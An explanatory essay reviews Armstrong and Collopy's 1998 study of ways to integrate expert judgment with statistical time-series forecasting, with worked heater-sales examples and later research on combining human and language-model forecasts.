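# Armstrong and Collopy on integrating judgment with statistical forecasting

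## What the 1998 review asked and how it was made

Forecasts of quantities such as sales, prices and tax revenue come mainly from the judgment of people who know the situation and from statistical methods that project past figures forward. Integration is any procedure that uses both to produce one forecast. In *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, Armstrong and Collopy (1998) reviewed 47 empirical studies of such procedures. They concluded that the choice of procedure matters a good deal, and that the same expert knowledge can improve or worsen a forecast, depending on how forecasters use it.

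J. Scott Armstrong, who died in 2023, was a professor of marketing at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and founded the *Journal of Forecasting* in 1982, according to the school's obituary, *J. Scott Armstrong*. Fred Collopy, a professor of information systems at Case Western Reserve University, designed rule-based forecasting in 1989, according to Stanford University Press's *Contributors for Managing as Designing*. Rule-based forecasting is one of the methods the review covers.

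### The problem and its terms

A statistical method produces the same forecast from the same data, whether the figures record costs or revenues, good news or bad. But it uses only those data, and managers often know things that the data do not yet reflect. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy (2001), in *Rule-Based Forecasting*, give several examples: a strike or a stockout (when a product is sold out) whose effects have not yet reached the sales record, a natural disaster unlikely to recur, and a new competitor's arrival, which may have no precedent.

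People also make errors that a formula does not. They see more in the data than is there, and may judge the same figures differently on another day. They anchor, staying too close to a number they already have in mind. They double count, adjusting for something the statistical forecast already includes, and they lean towards the outcome they hope for. Armstrong and Collopy also cite laboratory research in which extra information made forecasts worse, sometimes while the forecasters grew more confident. Armstrong and Collopy therefore asked when integration is likely to help, and which procedure makes the best use of what people know.

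A time series is a quantity recorded at regular intervals. Suppose a firm sold 100, 110, 120 and 130 thousand heaters in four successive years. Extrapolation is a statistical forecast made only from the past values of the series. As Armstrong (2001) explains in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, it assumes that the variable will keep behaving as it has so far. Extending the straight line gives 140 thousand heaters for the fifth year. A simpler extrapolation, the random walk forecast, repeats the latest value and gives 130 thousand. The firm's sales manager, however, knows that a rival will enter the market in the spring, and expects 120 thousand. Domain knowledge is what the manager knows about heaters and rivals beyond the four sales figures.

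If the firm then sells 125 thousand, the straight-line forecast misses by 15 thousand, or 12 percent of the actual value, and the random walk forecast by 5 thousand, or 4 percent. Percentages let researchers compare errors across series of very different sizes. They summarize many forecasts with either the mean of the absolute percentage errors (the MAPE) or the median (the MdAPE). For errors of 4, 12 and 50 percent, the MAPE is 22 percent and the MdAPE is 12 percent, because the size of the largest error does not affect the median.

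Researchers usually state an improvement in accuracy as a percentage of the original error. Armstrong reports that seasonal adjustment, the removal of regular swings within the year, lowered the MAPE for 68 monthly economic series from 23.0 to 17.7 percent. This fall of 5.3 percentage points is an error reduction of about 23 percent.

Armstrong also gives a real example of using domain knowledge. The average price of gasoline at American pumps rose between 1962 and 1981, so an extrapolation from those years would go up. Adjusting for inflation removes most of the rise, except for a jump in 1979, 1980 and 1981. Armstrong attributes that jump to collusion among oil producers, and economists generally hold that collusion does not last. For a long-range forecast, he would therefore use judgment to lower the figures for those three years before extrapolating from the data.

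### How Armstrong and Collopy made the review

Others had surveyed the field before them. Bunn and Wright (1991), in *Interaction of Judgemental and Statistical Forecasting Methods*, had argued that informed experts forecast better than many researchers allowed, and that the joint use of judgment and statistics deserved more study than the contest between them. Armstrong and Collopy drew on that review and on three others that appeared between 1993 and 1996. Nearly all of their 47 studies dated from 1985 or later. (They put the number of exceptions at four in the abstract and at three in the text.)

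Armstrong and Collopy then sent a draft to the researchers whose work they cited and asked whether they had misread anything or overlooked a relevant study. They did this because a 1987 study of public health journals had found that authors frequently make mistakes when they summarize earlier research. Eight researchers replied, and Armstrong and Collopy revised the review and added further studies in response.

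The review covers forecasts of the expected value of a time series and barely covers the range of uncertainty around that value. Armstrong and Collopy left out surveys of people's own intentions because these treat judgment as data. They also left out judgmental bootstrapping, in which a statistical model imitates an expert's way of forecasting, and changes that managers make for planning reasons, such as producing 110 units a month to build up stock when the forecast is 100.

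The studies differ a great deal. In one, 14 people forecast ten series from a public forecasting competition. In another, security analysts forecast the earnings of 96 firms over eight years. In a third, warehouse planners forecast one day ahead. Some experimenters used artificial series, about which nobody could have had domain knowledge. A meta-analysis would convert such results to a common scale and average them. Armstrong and Collopy judged that there were too few studies for this, and that the problem was worse because many researchers had not reported conditions such as how much the forecasters knew or how unstable the series was. They recalculated the gain in accuracy from the published tables for a few studies, but mostly assessed the findings in words. They therefore rank procedures without estimating how much accuracy a forecaster loses by choosing a lower-ranked one. They also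 do not give their search terms or mark which works in their reference list are among the 47.

### Five procedures

Judgment is structured when people answer set questions and a rule fixed in advance applies their answers. Structure comes in degrees, and even the layout of the data can supply a little. Armstrong and Collopy cite experiments by Harvey and Bolger (1996), who found that people forecast more accurately from graphs than from tables when a series had a trend, but less accurately when it had none. Edmundson (1990) provided more structure with a computer program that had people judge the level, trend and seasonal pattern of a series separately. Their forecasts were more accurate than those from statistical methods alone.

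Armstrong and Collopy describe five procedures for integrating judgment with statistical forecasting, and arrange them in a diagram from less structured to more structured. The explanations below use the heater firm as an example.

1. *Revising a judgmental forecast.* The manager first commits to a forecast of 120 thousand, then sees the extrapolation of 140 thousand and decides whether to move.
2. *Combining.* The manager and the statistical method each produce a forecast, and a formula then merges the two. Equal-weights combining, the simple average, gives 130 thousand.
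3. *Revising an extrapolation.* The manager starts from the finished extrapolation of 140 thousand and changes it, perhaps to 125 thousand. This is judgmental adjustment.
4. *Rule-based forecasting.* Before any forecast exists, the manager answers set questions about the series, including whether outside forces are pushing sales up or down. If-then rules use the answers, together with features of the past figures, to weight several simple extrapolations.
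5. *Econometric models.* Before anyone estimates anything, the expert chooses the causal variables, say the price of heaters and household income, and states whether each should raise or lower sales. A regression then estimates from the data how strong each effect is.

Armstrong and Collopy do not count stepwise regression as an econometric model in this sense, because it selects variables statistically, without using domain knowledge.

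The procedures differ mainly in when the person acts. A manager who revises an extrapolation acts last and can overrule the method. An expert who codes a series for rule-based forecasting, or picks variables for a regression, does so before there is a forecast to react to. This timing matters to Armstrong and Collopy because they expect integration to succeed to the extent that the judgment and the statistical forecast are independent. One way to keep them independent is to fix any weights before anyone has seen the statistical forecast.

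### When to integrate at all

Armstrong and Collopy consider it worthwhile to integrate judgment with statistical forecasting only if three conditions hold. The first is that the forecaster has past figures that are still relevant to the future. A firm launching a highly innovative product often has no such figures, even for similar products, and a war or a new law can make a long record irrelevant.

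The judgment and the statistical forecast must also each contain information that the other lacks. Past figures already reflect most of what has happened, so domain knowledge helps mainly when it concerns recent or coming changes. For example, if management has decided to phase out a product by withdrawing all marketing support, people in the firm know about a change that the sales record does not show. Market prices do not meet this condition. A price on an open market already reflects many people's judgments, and if those are unbiased, one more opinion may add little.

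The people making the judgments must also be unbiased. A product manager who sees a rise in sales as the start of lasting growth but an equal fall as temporary fails this condition. Anyone with a stake in a particular outcome may fail it too, and including their forecast is likely to make the result less accurate than the statistical method alone. Armstrong and Collopy admit that the three conditions might seem obvious, but add that forecasters sometimes ignore them, especially the one about bias. If any of the three isn't met, integration can add little value or introduce error.

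### The ranking

Where the conditions hold, Armstrong and Collopy rank the uses of judgment. It is most effective as an input to statistical forecasting, less effective when people use it independently, and "least effective if used to revise quantitative forecasts". Rule-based forecasting and econometric models use judgment as an input, while judgmental adjustment is revision. The middle rank presumably covers combining, in which a person makes a forecast independently and a formula then merges it with the statistical forecast. Armstrong and Collopy do not rank the case where people revise their own forecast after seeing an extrapolation. They also claim, more generally, that forecasts become more accurate as both the judgments and the procedure for integrating them become more structured.

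Armstrong and Collopy recommend different procedures for different conditions, and not always the top-ranked ones. When the past figures are very uncertain or unstable, they prefer the simpler procedures (revising judgment, combining, and revising extrapolations), which they expect to do at least as well there and which are generally easier to carry out. When experts know a good deal about the future as well as the past, they recommend rule-based forecasting or an econometric model. They use equal-weights combining as the benchmark throughout. Much of this advice about when to use each procedure is speculation, as they acknowledge, because research had produced little direct evidence on how such conditions affect the accuracy of any procedure except rule-based forecasting.

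Armstrong kept the ranking's main advice in a 2001 checklist for forecasters, *Standards and Practices for Forecasting*, where he graded the evidence behind each principle. He rated the advice to integrate by rules fixed in advance as having strong empirical support. He claimed only some empirical support for the advice to use judgment as an input rather than to revise forecasts, and he noted that he and Collopy had inferred this advice from the research on integration.

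In 1999 the *International Journal of Forecasting* published a short comment by Nada Sanders of Wright State University on the review. She had already commented on an early version, and the review discusses several of her own studies. Sanders praised the work as timely and raised no objection to its conclusions. She repeated the claim that judgment does better as an input than as a revision, but left out the approach the review ranked between the two. She called drawing general conclusions from studies done under such varied conditions "a challenging task" and encouraged researchers to report the conditions of their studies in future.

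## Averaging a judgment with a statistical forecast

The equal-weights average, Armstrong and Collopy's benchmark, is the simplest way to combine a judgment with a statistical forecast.

### The arithmetic of combining

In the heater example, the manager forecast sales of 120 thousand and the extrapolation gave 140 thousand. If the firm sells 125 thousand, the forecasts miss by 5 and 15 thousand, a mean error of 10 thousand. Their average, 130 thousand, misses by only 5 thousand, because one forecast was too low and the other too high, so the errors partly cancel. If the firm sells 110 thousand, both forecasts are too high, by 10 and 30 thousand, so the errors don't cancel and the average misses by 20 thousand, the same as the mean error. The error of the average is never larger than the mean error of the two forecasts, and it is smaller whenever sales fall between them.

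Over many forecasts, the gain depends on how large the errors are and how closely they move together. Suppose neither forecast is biased, so that each is right on average. Let s1 and s2 be the standard deviations of their errors, a measure of typical size, and let r be the correlation between the errors: 0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they rise and fall in step. The error variance of the equal-weights average is

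(s1² + s2² + 2·r·s1·s2) / 4

and its square root is the average's own typical error. With s1 = s2 = 10 and r = 0, the variance is (100 + 100 + 0) / 4 = 50, and the typical error is about 7.1.

| Typical errors of the two forecasts | Correlation | Equal-weights average | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.8 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 10 and 20 | 0 | 11.2 | 8.9 |

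Averaging two equally accurate forecasts cuts the typical error by 29 percent if their errors are unrelated, but by only 5 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. This is why Armstrong and Collopy care so much about independence. Equal weights can do harm when one forecast is much worse than the other. If the typical errors are 10 and 20 and are unrelated, the average has a typical error of 11.2, which is worse than using the better forecast alone. With unrelated errors, the average is more accurate than the better forecast only when the weaker one's typical error is less than 1.73 times as large. At a correlation of 0.8, the limit is about 1.1 times.

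The weaker forecast may still be useful. In the last row, weights of 80 and 20 percent reduce the error to 8.9, lower than that of either forecast alone. Equal weights are a benchmark rather than an optimum, but they avoid the need to estimate s1, s2 and r, which is hard to do from a short record of past errors.

### The evidence in the review

Lawrence, Edmundson and O'Connor (1986) used 68 monthly series from the M-competition, a public forecasting contest. People without domain knowledge extended the series by eye, and the researchers combined their forecasts with those from exponential smoothing, an extrapolation method that gives recent figures more weight than old ones. Armstrong and Collopy report that combining lowered the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) by about 7 percent, with a larger gain one to six months ahead (8.9 percent) than 13 to 18 months ahead (6.2 percent). An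 equal-weights average of six statistical extrapolations lowered it by 6.1 percent on the same series, so adding judgment without domain knowledge to a statistical forecast helped about as much as combining several statistical forecasts.

The forecasters in Lobo and Nair's study (1990) had domain knowledge. Two groups of security analysts forecast the earnings of 96 firms over eight years, and two statistical methods forecast the same earnings. By Armstrong and Collopy's recalculation from the published results, combining analysts with a statistical method lowered the MAPE by 5.2 percent on average, compared with 2.1 percent for combining the two statistical methods and 0.6 percent for combining the two groups of analysts. Analysts who follow the same firms and read the same news presumably make similar errors, so averaging their forecasts removes little of the error.

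The largest gain, about 15.8 percent, came from warehouse planners, whom Sanders and Ritzman studied in papers published from 1989 to 1992. The planners knew their products well and forecast one day ahead. Combining helped on series of low to medium variability, but on highly variable series the planners did better alone. The arithmetic of averaging can explain this if extrapolation erred far more than the planners did on those series. The result fits less well with Armstrong and Collopy's advice that equal weights are especially suitable for uncertain and unstable series. That advice is sensible when nobody knows why a series varies so much, but the planners may well have known.

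All of these percentages compare the combination with the average component, not with the best one. By that measure, combining can never do worse, and it can look good even when it is a mistake. With errors of 10 and 20, the average component has an error of 15 and the combination 11.2, a gain of 25 percent, although anyone who used the better forecast would have had an error of 10. The comparison is fair for forecasters who have no idea which forecast is better, but a firm with good records of past errors cannot use it to decide whether to combine.

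### Setting the weights

Armstrong and Collopy would use equal weights unless there is good reason to expect one forecast to be better. They would put more weight on judgment after a large recent disruption whose causes the experts know, provided the experts have had good feedback on their accuracy. They would put more weight on the statistical forecast as the data become more plentiful and reliable. They also suggest splitting the forecast into the current level of the series and its future change. Experts are better at estimating where a series stands now than at predicting where it will go, so judgment should get more weight in estimating the level, and the statistical method should get more weight in forecasting the change.

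Armstrong and Collopy want forecasters to set the weights in advance, base them on research rather than their own opinions, and record them so that they can be improved later. A fixed formula leaves less room for bias and office politics, and prevents people from favoring their own forecasts. Lim and O'Connor (1995) had people make a forecast, showed them a statistical one, and let them combine the two as they saw fit. People put too much weight on their own forecast, even after learning how reliable the statistical forecasts were and how inaccurate their own had been.

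Bretschneider and colleagues (1989) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. American state governments that used a formal procedure to combine revenue forecasts were more accurate than states that weighted them subjectively. However, the states had chosen their own procedures, so the more competent forecasting offices may also have been the ones that adopted formal rules.

People who revise their own forecast after seeing a statistical one still gain from it. In Carbone and Gorr's experiment (1985), 14 people forecast ten M-competition series, then made extrapolations and used them to revise their first forecasts, which became more accurate. Lim and O'Connor (1996) found the same with artificial series, and a larger gain when they also gave people relevant information about causes. Neither experiment shows that revising a forecast this way works as well as taking a simple average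 of the two, and the 1995 experiment suggests that it doesn't.

### Are human and AI errors independent enough?

Recent research applies the same ideas to large language models, AI systems trained on text, which can forecast from news reports and general knowledge much as a human expert does. Most of the studies concern the probability of a yes-or-no event rather than the next value of a time series. Researchers usually score these forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25.

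Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared people's errors with those of OpenAI's GPT-5. One of their tests used forecasts of effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments. The correlation between human and AI errors was only 0.216, but the AI's mean squared error (0.0285) was nearly three times the people's (0.0104). By the formula above, and assuming no bias, an equal-weights average would have had an error of about 0.0116, slightly worse than the people alone. Byun and Wilder instead used a cautious weighting, designed for someone who does not know how accurate the AI is. After statistical correction, the human forecasts had an error of 0.00524, which the weighting lowered to 0.00510.

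They then instructed the AI to reason as a contrarian. It became less accurate (0.0351), but its errors now tended to go in the opposite direction from the people's (correlation −0.338), and the combined error fell further, to 0.00490. This was the only one of 12 attempts in which changing the instructions turned a positive correlation negative.

Byun and Wilder also report a correlation of 0.963 between human and AI errors on ForecastBench, a large test of forecasts about future events, which would leave almost nothing to gain from averaging. That figure deserves little weight, because they report an error of 0.514 for the human forecasts in the same data, about twice the error of always answering 50 percent. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports an error of 0.145 for the general public's median answer on a version of that benchmark. A fault in how the data record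 outcomes would affect both the human and AI errors and push their correlation up.

A larger study suggests that language models' judgments are modestly independent of existing forecasts. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) took 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical method. They asked four language models for their own probabilities and used earlier questions to learn the weights for combining these with the existing forecasts. The best model alone had a Brier score almost 25 percent worse than the existing forecasts, yet the combination improved on those forecasts by 3.35 percent. A model adds value when its disagreement with the existing forecast predicts that forecast's error. If a market price implies a 70 percent chance of an interest rate cut and the model gives 55 percent, the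 model helps only if market prices tend to be too high in such cases.

For 520 of these questions, the existing forecast was statistical, usually an average of several extrapolation methods, so the test is close to the procedure in the 1998 review. On those 520 questions, the combination lowered the Brier score from 0.1737 to 0.1691, or 2.7 percent. On market and crowd questions, the models added less where many people had already contributed. Their combined weight fell from about 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the least participation to 0.03 in the quarter with the most.

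Tiwari and colleagues also found that when a model saw the existing forecast before giving its own, the value of combining the two fell by about half. Armstrong and Collopy's advice to keep the two forecasts independent thus holds for AI as well. The evidence is limited because the models were small or dated and could not search for news. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the gain was also statistically indistinguishable from zero, though similar in size.

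Adding more AI forecasts to an average brings less variety than adding the same number of independent forecasts. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, and that the best combinations use models that are accurate but different. People's forecasts could also become less independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) raises the concern that many forecasters now privately consult the same AI, which would make their errors more alike and an average of their forecasts less useful.

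### How much weight people give AI advice

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 participants in a university course play a city manager forecasting quantities such as the number of grant applications. Participants made a forecast, saw a recommended number and then gave a final forecast. The researchers had set the recommended numbers beforehand and labeled them as coming from the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

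Liu and Sinchaisri modelled each final forecast as a weighted average of a person's own forecast and the advice. They estimated that people gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from the city's AI and 0.55 to advice from either the personal AI or the expert. On a second measure, the average share of the distance that people moved towards the advice, the figures were 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert. The order of the sources reverses between the two measures, so the experiment offers no good evidence that people trust AI more or less than an expert. On either measure, people gave roughly equal weight to the advice and their own forecast. When they saw both AI recommendations, they gave their own forecast a weight of 0.35, about a third.

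But people don't always look at available advice or treat it evenly. In ten rounds, participants had to type a short code to see the personal AI's number, and 20 of the 69 never saw it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people who received verbal advice from an opaque algorithm tended to stay near their first belief, and their response depended on their confidence and on whether the advice agreed with them. Lim and O'Connor's subjects were similarly stubborn about statistical forecasts.

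Imperfect advice can still improve a forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites a preregistered study in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts even when its instructions made it overconfident. It is unclear from that study whether people gained from the assistant's information or from thinking again.

### Whether people still add anything

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that the best AI systems likely forecast about as well as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Equal accuracy is no reason to drop the human forecasts, because averaging two equally good forecasts improves accuracy unless their errors are perfectly correlated.

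Tests against prediction markets, whose prices reflect many people's judgments, broadly support this. On 1,610 questions from actively traded markets, Alur and colleagues found that market prices scored 0.111, their AI system 0.126 and a weighted combination 0.106, where lower is better. The combination put about a third of the weight on the AI. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the combination scored 0.079, better than the market's 0.097 but worse than the AI's 0.075.

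In another test on the market questions in ForecastBench, the AI scored 0.085 without access to the market price and 0.075 with it, so the forecasts that went into the combination had probably used the price already. If so, human judgment had already improved the stronger forecaster by about 12 percent, and this second result shows only that counting that judgment twice didn't help.

Other AI systems seem to make poorer use of a market price. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum author, calculates in *The copier line* that 442 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse on market questions than the price they were given, and that none reliably beat it. Using a formula to combine the price with a separate AI forecast at least limits how far the AI can move the result from the market price.

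The strongest evidence against adding human judgment to a model's forecast comes from *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026). In that study, 346 managers, three trained investors and about 20 language models predicted which of 30 live Kickstarter projects would raise the most money. The people's rankings correlated with the actual results at between 0.04 and 0.45, and the best model's at 0.74. Combining the best person with the best model gave 0.67. The average was less accurate than the model alone, just as the average of errors of 10 and 20 is worse than an error of 10.

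Two features of the test favored the model alone. People and models saw the same standardized summaries, so people had little chance to contribute domain knowledge. The test therefore largely did not meet Armstrong and Collopy's condition that each side have information the other lacks. Csaszar and colleagues also identified the best model after the results were known. When they repeated the test on 26 other projects, the models' performance rankings in the two tests correlated at only about 0.54, so a firm could not have been sure of picking the best model beforehand.

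One could also assign each question to whichever forecaster is likely to be better at it. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) proved that, for classification tasks, the rule for assigning questions must identify where each forecaster is better, and that it cannot fully do so when the person relies on information the system cannot observe. A sales manager who has heard about a rival's plans has such information.

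## Adjusting a statistical forecast by hand

People most often combine judgment with statistics informally, by running forecasting software and then changing the result, although Armstrong and Collopy rank this use of judgment last. They cite a 1994 survey of 96 American corporations in which about 45 percent of respondents said they always adjusted their statistical forecasts and 9 percent said they never did.

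### The case against adjusting

The argument starts from people's tendency to see patterns in noise. Monthly sales rise and fall partly by chance, but people can explain almost any movement afterwards. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, give the example of a planner who thinks sales jumped because customers were stocking up before a price increase. Those customers had not stocked up before the previous year's increase, which the planner attributes to high interest rates. Such explanations give planners a reason to change the forecast even when the movement was random.

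People may also count the same information twice. Suppose the heater firm normally sells 10,000 heaters a month, and a discount in October raises sales by 50 percent. The firm's software already allows for the discount and forecasts 15,000. The sales manager doesn't know this and adds another 50 percent, which raises the forecast to 22,500 and makes it 50 percent too high. The same adjustment would have been right if the software had ignored the discount and forecast 10,000.

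Sroginis (2021), in *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting*, had 88 students forecast sales during a promotion. The students first saw past sales, a statistical forecast and remarks about the product, many of them worthless. When the statistical forecast left out the promotion, the students' adjustments reduced the error by 31 percent in one version of the experiment and 47 percent in another. When it already included the promotion, their adjustments increased the error by 25 percent in one version and had no statistically significant effect in the other.

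When the forecasts already included the promotion, the students still changed 70 to 83 percent of them, but by an average of only 1 to 3 percent, because increases and decreases largely cancelled out. In the published version of this research, *Use of contextual and model-based information in adjusting promotional forecasts*, Sroginis, Fildes and Kourentzes (2023) conclude that people in this position misinterpret the information and adjust too much. The experiment is thus better evidence of needless adjustment than of double counting in the strict sense, which would mean adding the promotion a second time.

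Planners may also want a particular outcome. Armstrong and Collopy report that 269 members of a forecasters' association rated their agreement with the claim that companies too often modify forecasts for political reasons. The average rating was 5.4 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In another survey, 64 percent of 45 managers at a large conglomerate believed that forecasts were frequently politically motivated. These surveys measure what people believe about their colleagues, not how biased the forecasts were.

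Planners cannot learn which adjustments work unless they record the original forecast, the change, the reason for it and the eventual result. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69 percent of companies claimed to record their reasons, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.

Even if all of this is true, adjusting the forecast may be worthwhile. If a biased planner knows that a large customer has just cancelled an order, using that knowledge may improve the forecast more than the bias harms it.

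### Mixed results in 1998

The studies that Armstrong and Collopy reviewed had mixed results. Carbone and colleagues (1983) asked people to adjust forecasts for 25 M-competition series knowing only each series' title and dates, and the changes tended to make the forecasts worse. Willemain found that adjustments improved forecasts of artificial series (1989) but not of 24 M-competition series (1991). Using simulated data, Sanders (1992) found some gains for series with little noise, especially when the level had shifted suddenly. People without domain knowledge can apparently spot a clear break that an extrapolation handles badly, but their adjustments do little good otherwise.

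Mathews and Diamantopoulos (1989) found that revisions by people who knew the products improved sales forecasts. Such gains do not always come from domain knowledge. In two studies of company earnings, adjustments improved the forecasts for highly variable series, but experts did no better than non-experts.

Weinberg (1986) studied forecasts for performances at an arts center. Experts adjusted an econometric model's forecasts in the right direction for 12 of 15 performances, but by so much that accuracy did not improve on average. The experts evidently had information that the model lacked, and smaller adjustments might have improved accuracy.

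### Economists and their models

Armstrong and Collopy accept that adjustments often improve short-term forecasts from econometric models of the economy. They think the benefit comes mainly from correcting the current level of the series, and that a mechanical rule can do this about as well. One such rule adds half of the model's latest error to its next forecast. Suppose a regression predicted sales of 126 thousand heaters for the fourth year and the firm sold 130 thousand, an error of 4 thousand. If the regression predicts 133 thousand for the fifth year, the rule raises this to 135 thousand.

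In 1990 Stephen McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared the published forecasts of four prominent forecasters with their models' unadjusted forecasts. Adjustment improved 62 percent of 841 forecasts for one quarter ahead. It improved 90 percent of those for short-term interest rates, which the forecasters could observe during the quarter but their quarterly models could not take into account. It improved only 36 percent of those for imports, about which the forecasters had little current information.

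McNees also divided each adjustment by the change that would have made the forecast perfect. Suppose the heater firm's manager hears about the new rival and cuts the forecast from 135 to 120 thousand, and the firm then sells 125 thousand. A perfect forecast required a cut of 10 thousand and the manager cut 15 thousand, so the ratio is 1.5. The manager cut too much, but the error still fell from 10 thousand to 5 thousand.

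| Ratio of actual to ideal adjustment | Effect on the forecast | Share of the 841 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Worse: wrong direction | 26% |
| 0 to 1 | Better, but the change was too small | 46% |
| 1 to 2 | Better, but the change was too large | 17% |
| Above 2 | Worse: right direction, far too large | 11% |

Armstrong and Collopy cite McNees for the finding that economists adjusted forecasts too aggressively and that this harmed accuracy. That is true compared with smaller adjustments, which would have been better in 54 percent of cases, but the adjusted forecasts were still usually better than the unadjusted ones.

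The results also suggest that a person can adjust forecasts better than a mechanical rule can. The unadjusted forecasts already included a fixed correction for recent errors, and the economists still improved on them. Armstrong and Collopy also cite McNees's 1996 conclusion that subjective adjustments were better than mechanical ones. However, the 1990 data cover only about three years, and the benefit was smaller for longer-range forecasts. Adjustment lowered the average error for 18 of 21 economic variables one quarter ahead, but for only 11 of them eight quarters ahead.

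All of these studies compare an adjusted forecast with the same forecast left alone. They can show whether adjustment helps, but they don't test the claim behind the ranking, that the same experts would have done better by supplying their knowledge as an input.

### What planners do in companies

Much larger studies of working planners appeared after the review. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) draws on more than 60,000 forecasts from a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. Adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often did harm. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

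In their 2007 article on the same companies, Fildes and Goodwin report that planners adjusted 75 percent of the forecasts. Some changes were so small that planners seemed to make them just to show they were doing their job. Planners tend to make large changes only when they have reliable information, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. The researchers attribute the poor record of upward changes to optimism. At the companies other than the retailer, more than a third of upward changes were in the wrong direction.

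Adjustments at the three non-retail companies lowered the MAPE by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the improvement would have been over 20 points if the planners had made only their downward changes. This shows how much the optimism reduced accuracy, but most firms could not ban upward changes, because planners would then be unable to prepare for a promotion missing from the software's forecast.

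The retailer's planners often wanted a figure that sales would rarely exceed, rather than the most likely sales, so that the shops would not run out of stock. If the software forecast sales of 500 units, they might enter 550. Their upward changes raised the MAPE from 32 to 65 percent, but this increase is a poor measure of their judgment. The firm made this easy to misunderstand by calling the figures forecasts.

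In *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025), Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets analyzed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Downward changes again did better than upward ones, particularly when they were large. The researchers found little evidence that planners made effective use of information the software lacked, which undermines the usual justification for adjusting.

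Planners seemed instead to respond to irrelevant cues. In their summary of this research, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) mention optimism and a large error in the previous forecast as reasons for adjusting. Methods such as exponential smoothing already take the latest error into account, so a planner who also reacts to it may be counting it twice. One remedy that worked in the 2025 study was to correct the adjusted forecasts statistically for bias.

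Sroginis studied planners at a British retailer who could either mark special events, such as "Back to college", as variables for the statistical model or change the finished forecast. They marked far too many events. When Sroginis rebuilt the forecasts with exponential smoothing, adding all the planners' events made no difference to the error in the weeks concerned. Keeping only the statistically significant variables reduced that error by about 10 percent.

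When planners changed the finished forecast for one product in one store during a promotion, the error was about 25 percent lower than that of Sroginis's rebuilt forecast. Changes they applied to a product in every store did much worse than the rebuilt forecasts. These comparisons are rough because the original statistical forecasts were not available, but they suggest that using judgment as an input does not guarantee success and that careful revisions based on detailed knowledge can help.

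### When adjustment may be the only option

The best argument for adjustment is that some events have no precedent in the data. If a fire closes a rival's factory, the heater firm has no past fires to use in estimating the effect on its sales, but the manager can make a sensible guess the same day. McNees gives examples from economics, including earthquakes, strikes and oil shocks. Fildes and Goodwin also consider adjustment crucial in most companies, because modelling the effects of coming events statistically is often impractical.

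Armstrong and Collopy reply that a forecaster who needs to allow for such an event should produce a new forecast instead of revising the old one. This is good advice when the method has a suitable input, such as a planned price in an econometric model. It is less helpful after the factory fire, because someone must judge the size of the effect either way.

Promotions are a weaker reason to adjust a forecast by hand, because firms run them repeatedly. Lancaster University's *Black Friday, Cyber Monday and Christmas sales* describes research in which fairly simple statistical methods predicted the effects of promotions automatically. Human experts also added value, but inconsistently.

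Armstrong and Collopy cite a 1996 review that was more favorable to judgment, in which Webby and O'Connor concluded that judgmental forecasts were better than statistical ones, especially over short periods and when the experts had good domain knowledge. This is a reason to include experts' knowledge in a forecast, but it doesn't show that revising a finished forecast is the best way to do so.

Forecasters who recommend adjustment usually do so on the condition that planners have important domain knowledge or know of a specific change in the environment. They also want planners to follow a structured procedure, document every change, check the results, and consider a mechanical combination instead of adjusting by hand. Armstrong and Collopy would agree with nearly all of this, so the two sides disagree more about how often planners follow good practice than about what it is.

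Armstrong and Collopy also recommend revising extrapolations when uncertainty is high, but this advice is more doubtful. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, describe a large field experiment in retailing by Revilla and colleagues. Automated AI forecasts did best over short periods with high uncertainty, while human involvement improved accuracy in stable conditions over longer periods. Uncertainty alone may be a poor reason to adjust, since a planner facing an unpredictable series may have no information that the software lacks.

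### Asking for the adjustment first

Armstrong and Collopy suggest that experts decide how to adjust a given model's forecast, for example by adding 2 percent, before they see it. The experts could not then anchor on the number or push it towards a target, and the firm could record each change and evaluate it later. This would not prevent double counting unless the experts also knew what the model already included. In 1998 Armstrong and Collopy knew of no tests of the idea.

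Researchers have since tested something close to it. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (2021) compares asking an expert for a complete forecast to feed into an algorithm with asking how much the algorithm should change its own forecast to allow for information that only the expert has. If the heater firm's manager gives a complete forecast, the answer mixes news about the rival with the manager's inconsistent reading of past sales, a task the algorithm can do better. Asking the manager only how much to adjust for the rival avoids that source of error.

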